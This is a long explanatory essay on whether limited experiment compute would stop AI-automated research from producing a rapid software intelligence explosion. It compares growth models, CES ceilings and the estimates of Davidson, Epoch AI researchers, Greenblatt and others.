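### What nobody knows about the tail

The best direct measurements are for a narrow kind of search, tuning the settings of an existing method. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) trained 1,024 models with randomly chosen settings in each of three cases (language modelling, text classification and images). In all three, the tail ends at a score that no choice of settings can beat on average. Close to that score, the remaining gap shrinks as K^(−2/γ), where K is the number of tests and γ is the number of settings that effectively matter. A thousand times as many tests cut the gap by a factor of 32 if γ = 4, but only by a factor of 3 if γ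 = 12. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) explains that near-best combinations become rarer when more settings matter. Random differences between runs also make the last small gains hard to detect.

So tuning one method eventually stops producing gains, however many tests a company runs, but a new method can raise the limit. Historical evidence points to a few very large gains from new methods. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency by 2023, and two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The larger was the move from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. However, they extrapolated these gains from small models, and the advantage of transformers grows with compute. If a new method's value depends on the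 scale at which developers use it, there is no single distribution of gains to measure.

A large early gain can also be misleading. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent raised an unusual image classifier's accuracy by 27 percentage points. About four-fifths of that gain came from the agent's first accepted idea, which was to add a feedforward sublayer, a standard component that the starting design lacked. The agent took its ideas from published papers, so the gain is better evidence of a weak starting point than of how often researchers discover something as good as the transformer.

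Records on standard benchmarks offer a longer history. *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (2023) found that successive improvements shrink more slowly than in speedrunning, where people compete to finish video games as fast as possible, with no sign of approaching a floor. It found only limited evidence that a power law describes this decline better than an exponential. Estimating the value of another test would also require knowing how many tests failed before each record, which a list of records doesn't include.

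Amodei's figures have the same gap. If gains above 2× are a tenth as common as gains above 1.2×, a Pareto tail through those two points makes gains above 10× about 1,400 times as rare as gains above 2×. If companies do find a 10× gain once in a while, the tail is probably heavier than that, or new discoveries keep shifting the distribution. It is impossible to tell without the actual frequencies. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes sudden, large improvements in algorithms as rare but possible, and the evidence as highly limited.

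The assumption that each test is an independent draw is also weak. Fifty variants of Muon would mostly fail together if the basic idea failed at scale, so they amount to fewer than fifty independent draws. Jones leaves correlated draws for later work, but he expects his results to hold if the correlation falls quickly as recipes become less similar.

Even a complete record of a company's tests might not show whether the tail is Pareto or lognormal. A Pareto tail with β of about 4.2, suitably scaled, gives the same best results as the lognormal in the table at both 1,000 and 1,000,000 tests. At a billion tests the lognormal gives 403 and the Pareto about 610, but luck in a single search could easily hide that difference. Yet if a company doubles its testing every year, its progress will be steady with the Pareto tail but gradually slow with the lognormal.

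## The view that experiment compute is the limit

Suppose an AI company suddenly had a million automated researchers, each as good as its best human one, but no extra chips. They could code thousands of new optimisers overnight, but most of those optimisers would have to wait for a free chip before they could be tested. People who see experiment compute as the main limit think this wait would determine how fast the company's algorithms improved.

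Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, doubts this view but summarises it well in the organisation's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025): "You need to actually run the experiments to know what works." Better researchers can choose better experiments and waste less compute, but they can't know a result before someone has run the experiment. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* also describes AI companies as short of computing power for experiments rather than researchers.

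Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at the research group Epoch AI before founding a company that aims to automate all work, have done the most to develop the argument. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, reaches a similar conclusion through somewhat different reasoning. All three doubt that there will be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster while the hardware stays fixed, though none of them expects AI progress to be slow.

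### Weitzman's model applied to machine learning

Most parts of Weitzman's model have a counterpart in AI research.

| Weitzman's economy | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| Useful ideas | Methods that work, such as Muon |
| New combinations to test | Untried methods, and untried combinations of known ones |
| Resources spent on research, J | Experiment compute |
| Chance of success for a given spending per candidate, π | Chance that a trial run of a given size yields a useful method |
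| Output, which pays for research | The company's total compute, part of which goes to experiments |

Weitzman's model closely matches AI research in the number of candidates, since there are soon more possible training recipes than anyone can run. Compute also gets used up just as his research budget does. An hour of chip time used on one trial can't be used on another, and twice as many chips can run twice as many trials of the same size.

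Weitzman's model fits small tests less well. It assumes that the first dollar spent on a candidate achieves the most, but a training run that is too small may reveal nothing. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses the transformer and the mixture of experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each token) as breakthroughs that help only at large scale. If many good methods are like that, a test must reach a minimum size to be useful, and a company gains nothing by spreading its compute thinly over more candidates. Testing would then be even scarcer than in Weitzman's model.

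The feedback from ideas to testing is different too. In Weitzman's economy, useful ideas raise output, and the extra output pays for more tests. A better optimiser doesn't produce any chips. With fixed hardware, the company can do the same number of operations next year however many good methods it finds this year. That resembles the earlier example of a society with fixed testing capacity, whose growth slowed every year. (Better algorithms may reduce the compute that each experiment needs, which is one of Davidson's main objections.)

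J is the part of Weitzman's model that fits AI research least well, because it is a single research budget that covers both the breeder's time and the wheat plots. Automated researchers would make thinking far more plentiful without adding to the compute for trials, so the model needs two inputs instead of one. Even that is a simplification, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiment compute, inference compute and training compute as three separate possible bottlenecks.

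### The ceiling when compute is fixed

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a constant-elasticity production function, or CES function:

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K now stands for experiment compute, and L is cognitive labour. All three are measured relative to today, so they start at 1. The parameter α is the weight of compute, and ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the inputs are complements.

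Now keep compute at K = 1 and let labour grow without limit. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. The labour term disappears, leaving

Y_max = α^(1/ρ).

With equal weights, α = ½ and the ceiling is 2^(−1/ρ). That is 32 times today's pace (2⁵) for ρ = −0.2, and about 6 times (2^2.5) for ρ = −0.4. Neither more researchers nor cleverer ones can raise the pace above this ceiling, because the formula treats greater cleverness as more L.

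The table shows how the pace approaches the ceiling. The column for ρ = 0 is the borderline case, known as Cobb–Douglas, which has no ceiling.

| Cognitive labour | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× today's | 3.2× | 2.8× | 2.4× |
| 100× | 10× | 6.0× | 3.9× |
| 1,000× | 32× | 10× | 4.9× |
| 1,000,000× | 1,000× | 24× | 5.6× |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32× | 5.7× |

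The three columns differ little with ten times the labour, but by a factor of almost 200 with a million times the labour. A company whose research speeds up by a factor of two or three after adopting AI agents therefore learns very little about whether it is heading for a ceiling.

The ceiling depends about as much on the weights as on ρ. Forethought assumes equal weights throughout, but nobody has measured the weight of compute well. For ρ = −0.4, raising that weight to 0.7 lowers the ceiling to 2.4 times today's pace, and reducing it to 0.3 raises the ceiling to 20 times.

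The formula also puts a ceiling on progress when compute is unlimited but the amount of thinking is fixed. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 interview with Erdil and Besiroglu, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil replied that either input can be the bottleneck, and a badly run company can waste its chips. He compared the two inputs to an army's leadership and its number of soldiers, since an army of 100 people won't get far even with excellent leaders.

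### A number from manufacturing

So a great deal depends on ρ, but Erdil and Matthew Barnett acknowledge in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that they know of no good estimate of it for AI research. As a starting point, they look to other parts of the economy, citing a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. This means that if labour becomes 10% more expensive relative to machines, manufacturers use about 7% less labour per machine.

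A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43. Davidson rounds this to −0.4, which gives the ceiling of about 6 times today's pace. Without the rounding, the ceiling is 5 times today's pace. Other economic estimates of ρ that he has heard of range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

Erdil and Barnett argue that a number from factories should apply to AI research because complementary inputs are common in the economy, so anyone who expects AI research to be an exception needs a reason. They add that researchers have already automated much of their own work with software libraries, laboratory equipment and coding tools, and that science didn't speed up sharply as a result. This second argument was stronger when they made it in 2025, before AI agents were carrying out whole experiments.

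The comparison is weak evidence about the size of ρ. It shows that a ceiling of 6 would be unremarkable by the standards of other industries, but not that AI research has one. Erdil and Barnett call their own evidence low-quality and don't rule out a σ of 1 or more. Direct estimates for AI research, such as those in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), point in opposite directions.

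### When each advance takes more trials

The ceiling limits how fast progress can be at the start. The next step in the argument is that progress won't stay there, because ideas get harder to find. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses a standard growth equation, which Jones proposed in 1995:

g = θ × A^(−β) × E^λ.

Here A is software efficiency, g is its growth rate, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The parameter β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises, and λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. The ratio r = λ/β gives the returns to research. Each time efficiency doubles, research effort must rise by a factor of 2^(1/r) to keep g constant.

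The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed changes and record the gains. For Stockfish, r is about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Effort is measured here by the number of tests, so the estimate is unusually relevant to the argument about compute. If r is 0.83, then each time the program's efficiency doubles, developers must run 2.3 times as many tests per day to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate.

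If thinking were the only input, progress would slow down with an r below 1, even without a compute limit, and accelerate with an r above 1. Suppose that AI systems on a fixed set of chips do all the research. When efficiency doubles, the same chips do twice as much thinking, so effort rises in proportion to A and growth is proportional to A^(λ − β). For four other kinds of software, the median estimates of r are above 1, but the data are too limited to be sure. Erdil and Barnett conclude from this earlier work that a software intelligence explosion would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were all that mattered, but they think it unlikely because research also needs experiments.

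A rough calculation combines the two steps. It assumes that a company's software efficiency currently triples every year, that its stock of chips stays fixed, and that it suddenly gets unlimited automated researchers. It uses the value of r from Stockfish and sets λ to 1. Under these assumptions, the pace of software progress jumps to the ceiling and then falls as ideas get harder to find.

| | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Gain in year 3 |
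|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace, if it continued | 3× | 3× | 3× |
| Ceiling of 6 (ρ = −0.4) | 5.9× | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| Ceiling of 32 (ρ = −0.2) | 23× | 1.8× | 1.4× |

In both cases, progress falls below today's pace within nine months. By then efficiency has risen about fourfold with the lower ceiling and about eighteenfold with the higher one. From the second year on, the ceiling makes almost no difference to the pace of progress, because a company that started faster has used up more of the easy ideas.

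Erdil and Barnett write that a σ of 0.7 is enough to make a software intelligence explosion fizzle out before efficiency has improved tenfold. They don't show the calculation, but a fourfold gain before the pace drops below today's is consistent with their claim. A 23-fold gain in one year would be extraordinary, but it would fall far short of what Davidson calls a software intelligence explosion, a rise in effective compute of at least 100,000-fold in less than a year.

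The calculation assumes that a chess program is a good guide to AI research and that experiments will never need less compute. Epoch AI presents the second assumption only as a possibility, saying that software progress may not reduce this compute much.

Naam estimates that the whole feedback loop from better AI to better AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If a loop sustains itself when each improvement leads to another just as large, a 10% improvement today leads to a further improvement of only 1–2%. His argument is broader than Erdil and Besiroglu's, since a loop could be this weak for reasons unrelated to chips. According to the economics writer Noah Smith in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Naam holds that faster progress will take exponentially more compute and money because of diminishing returns. In a follow-up,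 *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), Naam also doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas provide some support. Smith reports that they found AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has cost more in research spending than the last, as one would expect if ideas were getting harder to find. The finding of acceleration conflicts with another of Naam's arguments, that there was no sign of it yet. So does a November report by the evaluation group METR, which attributes most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI. Naam says he could be wrong and that better data are needed.

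### Software and hardware have improved together

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue from history. Of the software fields they have looked at, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress. In 2025, Epoch AI put both rates at about 3–4× a year. In the interview with Patel, Besiroglu adds that traditional software improved by roughly 30% a year, which he says is about as fast as chips improved over the same period. AI software improved at about that rate too until deep learning arrived, when its progress and the growth in compute sped up together.

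Jones's equation predicts this pattern if g is constant, research effort depends mostly on compute, and r is close to 1. For g to stay constant, E^λ has to grow at the same rate as A^β, so efficiency grows at r times the rate of research effort. Under these conditions, software and hardware improve at about the same rate.

Besiroglu sees two further signs that compute is the limit. The first is that most new algorithms and architectures come from companies with many chips rather than from universities, which have few. The second is that several of the most important advances were ways of getting more out of hardware. The transformer made better use of chips working in parallel, and FlashAttention made one of the transformer's main operations more efficient.

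Patel objected that two things can grow together without one causing the other. When investors put more money into AI, companies buy chips and hire researchers at the same time, and the best researchers tend to go where the chips are. Epoch AI concedes that the matching rates show only that compute is important, not how far thinking could replace it.

To find that out, someone would have to change either the amount of compute or the number of researchers a great deal while holding the other fixed. Erdil points out that nobody knows what would have happened if the whole industry had had a thirtieth of its compute. A single researcher might have some idea of how they would cope with a thirtieth of their own, but they would still benefit from discoveries others made with more. Besiroglu says that some companies have several teams training models with different amounts of compute and different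 numbers of people. He would like to see the results but knows of none that are public. Even those comparisons might not help much, because a company rarely lets its compute and staff get far out of balance.

### When the supply of chips grows

Compute is growing fast, although the discussion so far has treated it as fixed. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. If the additions keep growing at 2.5× a year, the total stock of compute will eventually grow at that rate too.

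A single company's compute can grow faster than the world's for a while. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, so they could buy a larger share. Epoch AI also reports that the size of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But the three companies' combined share can't exceed 100%, so in the long run their compute can't grow faster than the world's.

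In the CES function, a company's maximum research effort rises in proportion to compute, so 2.5 times the chips raise it 2.5 times. This is enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. With the Stockfish value of r, software efficiency would settle into growth of about 2.1× a year (2.5^0.83). If training compute also grew 2.5× a year, effective compute would grow more than fivefold a year. This growth is very fast but steady, and it would slow if chip production slowed.

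Automated researchers would still help. With an unlimited supply of them, software efficiency would eventually be about 4 times higher if ρ = −0.4, and about 18 times higher if ρ = −0.2, than if cognitive labour only kept pace with compute. If efficiency grows 2.1× a year, that is a lead of about two years in the first case and four in the second. After that, the growth rate would again depend on the supply of chips.

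For growth to keep accelerating, AI would have to speed up chip production as well. Erdil and Barnett think this would require using AI throughout the semiconductor supply chain, and probably in much of the wider economy that supplies it. They expect economic growth to accelerate greatly eventually, but through automating ordinary work rather than AI research alone. In the interview, Erdil says building a new industrial city of robot factories in the desert is much more plausible than a software intelligence explosion.

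Besiroglu allows one exception. When Patel asked how likely a software intelligence explosion would be if artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across the board) arrived as early as 2027, Besiroglu said the probability would be quite high. Compute wouldn't have grown much by then, so most of the progress would have to have come from software. Both he and Erdil thought this scenario was unlikely at the time, since Erdil didn't expect AI to be able to do every remote job until about 2045.

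## The view that compute is not a hard limit

A better training method can let a company run more experiments on the same chips. Muon roughly halved the compute needed to reach a given loss, so a company that had enough compute for 10,000 experiments reaching that loss can now run about 20,000. Davidson argues in his note for Forethought that research needs experiments rather than compute as such. If he is right, the ceiling in the CES function rises as algorithms improve.

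The forecasting group AI Futures Project and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also doubt that compute sets a hard limit, partly for other reasons.

### More tests from the same chips

The number of tests a company can run is

N = A × K / c,

where A is software efficiency relative to today, K is experiment compute, and c is the compute that a test of a given capability takes with today's algorithms. If K stays fixed and A doubles, N doubles.

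Automated researchers run on chips too. If doubling A also halves the compute each researcher needs, the company gets twice as much cognitive labour. Both inputs to research then double, and a CES function doubles its output when both inputs double, however low ρ is. The ceiling becomes N × α^(1/ρ), with N measured relative to today, so it rises in proportion to A.

This creates a feedback from ideas to testing in machine learning, similar to the one in Weitzman's economy. If the price of a test halved whenever the stock of ideas doubled, a fixed budget would buy more tests every year, and growth in the earlier example would stay at 119% instead of slowing.

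Whether progress accelerates still depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Jones's equation, research effort again rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses median values equivalent to λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25. The table shows how much the growth rate changes each time efficiency doubles, using those values and equal weights for labour and compute.

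| | Number of tests stays fixed | Number of tests doubles with efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 | +4% | +27% |
| ρ below 0, thinking already abundant | −16% | +27% |

The bottom row shows that progress slows down if the number of tests is fixed, however many researchers the company has, but accelerates if each test needs less compute, whatever the value of ρ.

With the Stockfish estimate of λ/β, about 0.83, progress would instead slow down even if tests needed less compute. Experiments mostly involve training and automated researchers mostly use inference, so their efficiency may also improve at different rates. If ρ is negative, whichever input grows more slowly becomes the bottleneck.

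### Tests near the frontier

So far a test has kept its value as it gets cheaper. But suppose a company doubles its efficiency and uses the gain to train a more capable model. An experiment that reaches last year's loss is now further from the model the company wants to build, and it may not show what will work there. If only near-frontier experiments are useful, and each takes 1% of the compute of the largest run, T, then

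N = K / (0.01 × T) = 100 × K / T.

Because A cancels out, the company gets the same number of useful tests every year if its hardware is fixed. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for research and for final training in the same proportion, so greater efficiency does not remove this bottleneck by itself.

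Davidson anticipated the objection and gave two answers. First, companies may be able to learn from tests that are an ever smaller fraction of the largest run, though this depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. Second, he says that the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the previous ten years, so the world could run significantly fewer near-frontier experiments. He argues that algorithmic progress would have slowed down if these experiments had been a real bottleneck, and it didn't.

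The historical answer counts against the claim that progress rises and falls with the number of near-frontier tests. It is much weaker evidence that companies could manage with very few of them. A company relies on the tests it can run itself, and that number may have fallen less than the worldwide total. A company that raises its spending on a model from $1 million to $100 million can still run 500 tests at 0.1% of the new size if it spends another $50 million.

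Such tests may not have been scarce, either. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. The experiment compute would have been enough for 900 tests, each using 1% as much compute as all the final runs together. The effect of a fall to 900 tests is weak evidence about the effect of a fall to nine.

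Growing hardware also let researchers look for methods that work only at each new scale, a benefit that would end if the hardware stayed fixed. Davidson and Houlden try to allow for this by comparing two estimates of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months by measuring the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, which should leave out most of the benefit of growing scale.

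Total experiment compute was also rising throughout the decade. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses Jones's equation with experiment compute as the only input to research. If experiment compute grows exponentially, software efficiency eventually does too, which fits the historical record. But if compute stops growing, the growth rate of efficiency falls towards zero. The record therefore fits both Davidson's account and one in which progress slows unless compute keeps growing.

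Much also depends on how the company uses its efficiency gains. It could use them to train a model of the same capability with less compute. The largest run then shrinks to T/A, a test at 1% of its size shrinks too, and the number of near-frontier tests rises with A. The company would get a rapidly growing workforce of automated researchers, each no more capable than before. It could then have them design a more capable model, but it might need large tests again to do so. The fall in compute per test is therefore a strong argument against a fixed limit on AI efficiency, but a weaker one against a limit on AI capability.

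### Greenblatt's objections to the CES function

Greenblatt's first objection is that a low ρ does not fit the history of the field. He estimated in 2025 that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since AlexNet, while labour in frontier research had grown by only three or four. AlexNet was the 2012 image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom.

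Suppose that compute and labour were in balance in 2012, with equal weights and a ρ of −0.4. If compute has since grown 100-million-fold and labour a thousandfold, even unlimited compute would now speed up progress by less than 3%, because labour would be the bottleneck. That would make it hard to explain why AI companies still spend enormous sums on chips and why their researchers still ask for more.

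Davidson accepts this as a good reason to put ρ above −0.2 if the input is raw compute. It is less persuasive if the input is the number of near-frontier tests, which has not grown by orders of magnitude. As the frontier advances, companies have to buy more chips just to keep running the same number of these tests, and that is roughly what they have done.

A second objection compares today's AI companies with a hypothetical slower one. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with the same total compute as today's but fewer researchers and less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress than today's should also expect a company with many automated researchers to make much more. Davidson and Houlden give the slower company a thirtieth as many researchers, each thinking a thirtieth as fast.

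If ρ is −0.4, that 900-fold cut in cognitive labour makes progress about 190 times slower, while a 900-fold increase makes it only 4.8 times faster. It would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of extra thinking ran out just above the current level, but companies' spending may explain it. They buy chips and hire people until neither is much scarcer than the other, which could well put the current balance close to the bend in the curve. The slow company would also suffer because today's research methods suit today's mix of people and chips. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that thinking matters a great deal now than it is that a thousand times more of it would help as much.

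### Smarter and faster researchers

Estimates of ρ from factories show the effect of adding workers, but automated researchers could also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times as fast. This already matches the maximum speed-up for ρ = −0.4, which is supposed to hold for unlimited labour of any quality.

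Eight guesses are weak evidence for the number, but there is a good reason to treat cleverness separately. Choosing experiments that are twice as likely to succeed has the same effect as doubling the compute, so better judgement can speed up progress even when the number of experiments is capped. But a single improvement in judgement raises the pace only once, as with the expert who discards bad pairs in the example of Weitzman's model.

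Faster thinking helps less when experiments take a long time. If an experiment uses all of a company's chips for ten days, interpreting the result in a minute instead of a day saves less than a tenth of the total time.

### Stretching the factory estimates

Davidson also objects more generally to using numbers from manufacturing, because economists often estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two. Applying these estimates to a thousandfold or millionfold increase in labour assumes that the same curve holds far beyond the data. Economists use the CES function largely because it is mathematically convenient, and nobody has tested it over such a wide range.

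This is a strong reason to distrust a precise ceiling, but it isn't evidence that the real ceiling is higher. For that, Davidson cites estimates over longer periods, which tend to give a ρ closer to zero. Cobb–Douglas, the borderline case with no ceiling, also describes long-run economic growth well. Jones has suggested that this is because people eventually invent production methods that make better use of whichever input has become plentiful. Factories may take decades to do this, but Davidson thinks that fast automated researchers could reorganise AI research in days or weeks. This assumes that they can find a way to do research with much less compute, which is largely what the two sides disagree about.

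In principle, thinking can replace compute completely. Greenblatt has pointed out that an unlimited number of researchers could simulate a training run by doing all the arithmetic in their heads. But automated researchers think on chips, and simulating the run this way would use far more compute than running it. Davidson offers Greenblatt's argument only as a reason why a negative ρ, which would make compute a hard limit, can't hold in the extreme limit.

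### How low can the ceiling be?

Davidson also thinks that most economic estimates of ρ imply ceilings that are too low to believe. He considers a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times somewhat implausible. His view comes from talking with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant cognitive labour. They could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software. A washing machine factory, by contrast, has less to gain from such optimisation and has no equivalent of running an experiment at a smaller scale.

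Davidson and Houlden collected several estimates of the speed-up if 30 AI systems replaced each human researcher and each system thought 30 times as fast. They count the 30 systems as only about 8, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Cognitive labour therefore rises about 230-fold. The table compares their estimates with what the CES function gives for the same increase.

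| Source of the estimate | Speed-up in software progress |
|---|---|
| Five AI researchers, asked about the total | 10× |
| The same researchers, asked about each source of gains | 28× |
| AI Futures Project, from a survey about having less compute | 21× |
| CES function, ρ = 0 | 15× |
| CES function, ρ = −0.2 | 7.5× |
| CES function, ρ = −0.4 | 4.3× |

All three survey estimates are well above the result for ρ = −0.4. The AI Futures Project produced its estimate for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, by asking AI researchers how much slower they would work with a tenth of their compute. They said about 40%. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, a researcher with a 900th of the compute would still work at 22% of normal speed. That loss is surprisingly small, but Erdil's caution about other people's discoveries applies to such answers.

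The researchers were also guessing about a situation that none of them had experienced. Davidson and Houlden settle on a more cautious range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. The median is close to the CES result for ρ = −0.2, so it is compatible with a ceiling.

*AI 2027* also estimated how much of the speed-up would come from sources such as smaller experiments, better priorities and less wasted compute. Even after allowing for limited compute, it estimated a speed-up of 5 times from AI that matches the best human coders and 417 times from AI that surpasses the best human researchers. The forecast therefore relies much more on better judgement than on faster coding.

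The AI Futures Project has since modelled progress with constant compute in more detail. The model combines a version of Jones's equation with fixed shares of compute for training, experiments and automated coders. It assumes that a company can always build on the training it has already done. If a new architecture forced the company to start training from scratch, a shortage of compute would hurt it more than the model predicts.

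### One route may be enough

In a CES function with a negative ρ, the scarcest input limits how fast progress can go. Davidson suggests that progress may instead depend on the best available route. A company could try to learn from small trials, have models generate their own training data, or improve the scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. If just one of these routes needs little compute and yields enough progress, the company can take it. Davidson lists the objections roughly from least to most important, and this one comes last.

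Compute can't stop progress unless it limits every route, so the argument is logically sound. But a route can be cheap without leading very far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an AI system with two necessary parts whose compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

If each part starts out using half the resources and AI can improve only the second, then even cutting the second part's use to zero would at most double overall efficiency. Growth would speed up only temporarily. Better scaffolding could have the same problem if further progress also required a better underlying model. Davidson needs a route that leads most of the way to much more capable AI, and he names candidates but doesn't show that any of them leads that far.

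### Davidson's estimate and later revisions

Davidson concluded in 2025 that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. With 1,000 times today's cognitive labour, the rates of progress at the two ends of this range differ only by a factor of about three. With 100,000 times the labour, progress is 20 times as fast as today if ρ = −0.2 and 316 times as fast if ρ = 0. He therefore thinks compute is unlikely to block a software intelligence explosion in its early stages, but could well do so after efficiency has improved by a few orders of magnitude.

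Even with compute bottlenecks, he put the probability of such an explosion at 10–40%. It would raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year, without more hardware. At the recent growth rate of about 10× a year, that rise would take five years. He wasn't sure that he disagreed with Epoch AI's overall conclusion, although a simple use of the economic estimates would give a much lower probability than his.

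A few months later, Davidson and Houlden simulated what would happen after AI had fully automated AI research. In their model, progress accelerates if r, which here includes the weight of labour in research, is above 1. They started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and raised it to 4, mainly because better algorithms also produce more capable researchers. They then lowered it to 3 because experiment compute would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers would have no new hardware scales to explore, and to 1.2 because returns would probably have worsened by then.

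With a wide range around that median, the simulation gave a probability of about 60% that software improvements would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% that they would compress more than ten. The probability for more than five years lies between these, so the result is similar to Davidson's earlier estimate or somewhat higher, though it applies only once automation is complete.

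The simulation sets ρ to 0, which Davidson had called probably a bit too high. But it keeps the number of experiments fixed, so it leaves out the benefit of tests that need less compute. Davidson and Houlden write that the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model, which is close to the objection Davidson had rejected in his note.

Automation could speed up progress considerably without an explosion. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* assumes that compute keeps growing and that the feedback from better AI to better research is too weak to sustain acceleration. If each improvement leads to another half as large, for example, the improvements still add up to twice the first one. Under Davidson's best guesses, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast as before, and overall AI progress 2.1 times as fast.

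By September 2026, Davidson had joined Chan and colleagues in describing the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed. They write that the limited data available suggest a software intelligence explosion is impossible if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it is unclear whether it does.

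## The view that good ideas are the scarce input

Prime Intellect's agents made about 10,000 trial runs in May, and when the company required new ideas, none of those ideas beat the baseline. With ten times as many chips, the agents could have made about 100,000 runs, but the extra runs wouldn't have improved poor ideas.

On this third view, few of the many possible training recipes are promising, so progress depends more on judgement about what to test than on the number of tests. Weitzman's model leaves out this judgement, though in the earlier example an expert who discarded bad pairs made growth ten times as fast. The economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl have built several models of research in which AI does part of the expert's work.

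### Searching a growing number of combinations

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, begin with how much a researcher knows. If the world has A ideas, each researcher has access to A^φ of them, with φ between 0 and 1. When φ is 0.5, a researcher knows 10 ideas out of 100, but only 100 out of 10,000. As in Jones's model, where each ingredient is either in or out, this gives

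Z = 2^(A^φ)

possible combinations. Most are useless, and people have already found many of the useful ones. The number of new discoveries in each period is

b × (Z^ε − 1)/ε,

where b is a constant and ε, between 0 and 1, measures how well researchers can search. When Z is large, 1% more combinations bring about ε% more discoveries. At ε = 0 the formula becomes b × ln Z.

In the table, doubling a researcher's knowledge from 20 ideas to 40 raises the number of combinations from about a million to about a trillion.

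| ε | Increase in discoveries |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2× |
| 0.1 | 5× |
| 0.5 | About 1,000× |
| 1 | About 1,000,000× |

With any fixed ε above 0, growth would explode as knowledge accumulated. The model produces the steadier growth that economists observe only if the ability to search weakens as combinations multiply, so that ε falls towards 0. Discoveries then rise only in proportion to A^φ, the number of ideas a researcher knows. This matches Jones's equation for research progress, with β = 1 − φ.

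AI could raise φ, because a language model is trained on far more text than any one person could read. At φ = 0.6, a researcher would know about 250 of the 10,000 ideas instead of 100. AI could also keep ε from falling, by predicting which combinations are valuable. Today's models clearly have the breadth of knowledge, but people who think good ideas are scarce doubt that the models can make these predictions.

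### Ranking candidates before testing them

When tests cost money, trying the most promising candidates first saves money. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model a search in which a predictive model ranks the candidates and an innovator tests them one after another. Before AI, scientists ranked candidates using theory or intuition.

The model expresses the ranking as a hazard function, a tool from the study of survival times. In mortality statistics, the hazard at age 80 is the chance of dying at that age among people who have lived that long. Here the hazard h(k) is the chance that candidate number k on the list works, given that all the earlier ones have failed. The chance that the first n candidates all fail is

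S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)).

The innovator runs a second test only if the first fails, a third only if the first two fail, and so on. The expected number of tests is therefore 1 + S(1) + S(2) + …

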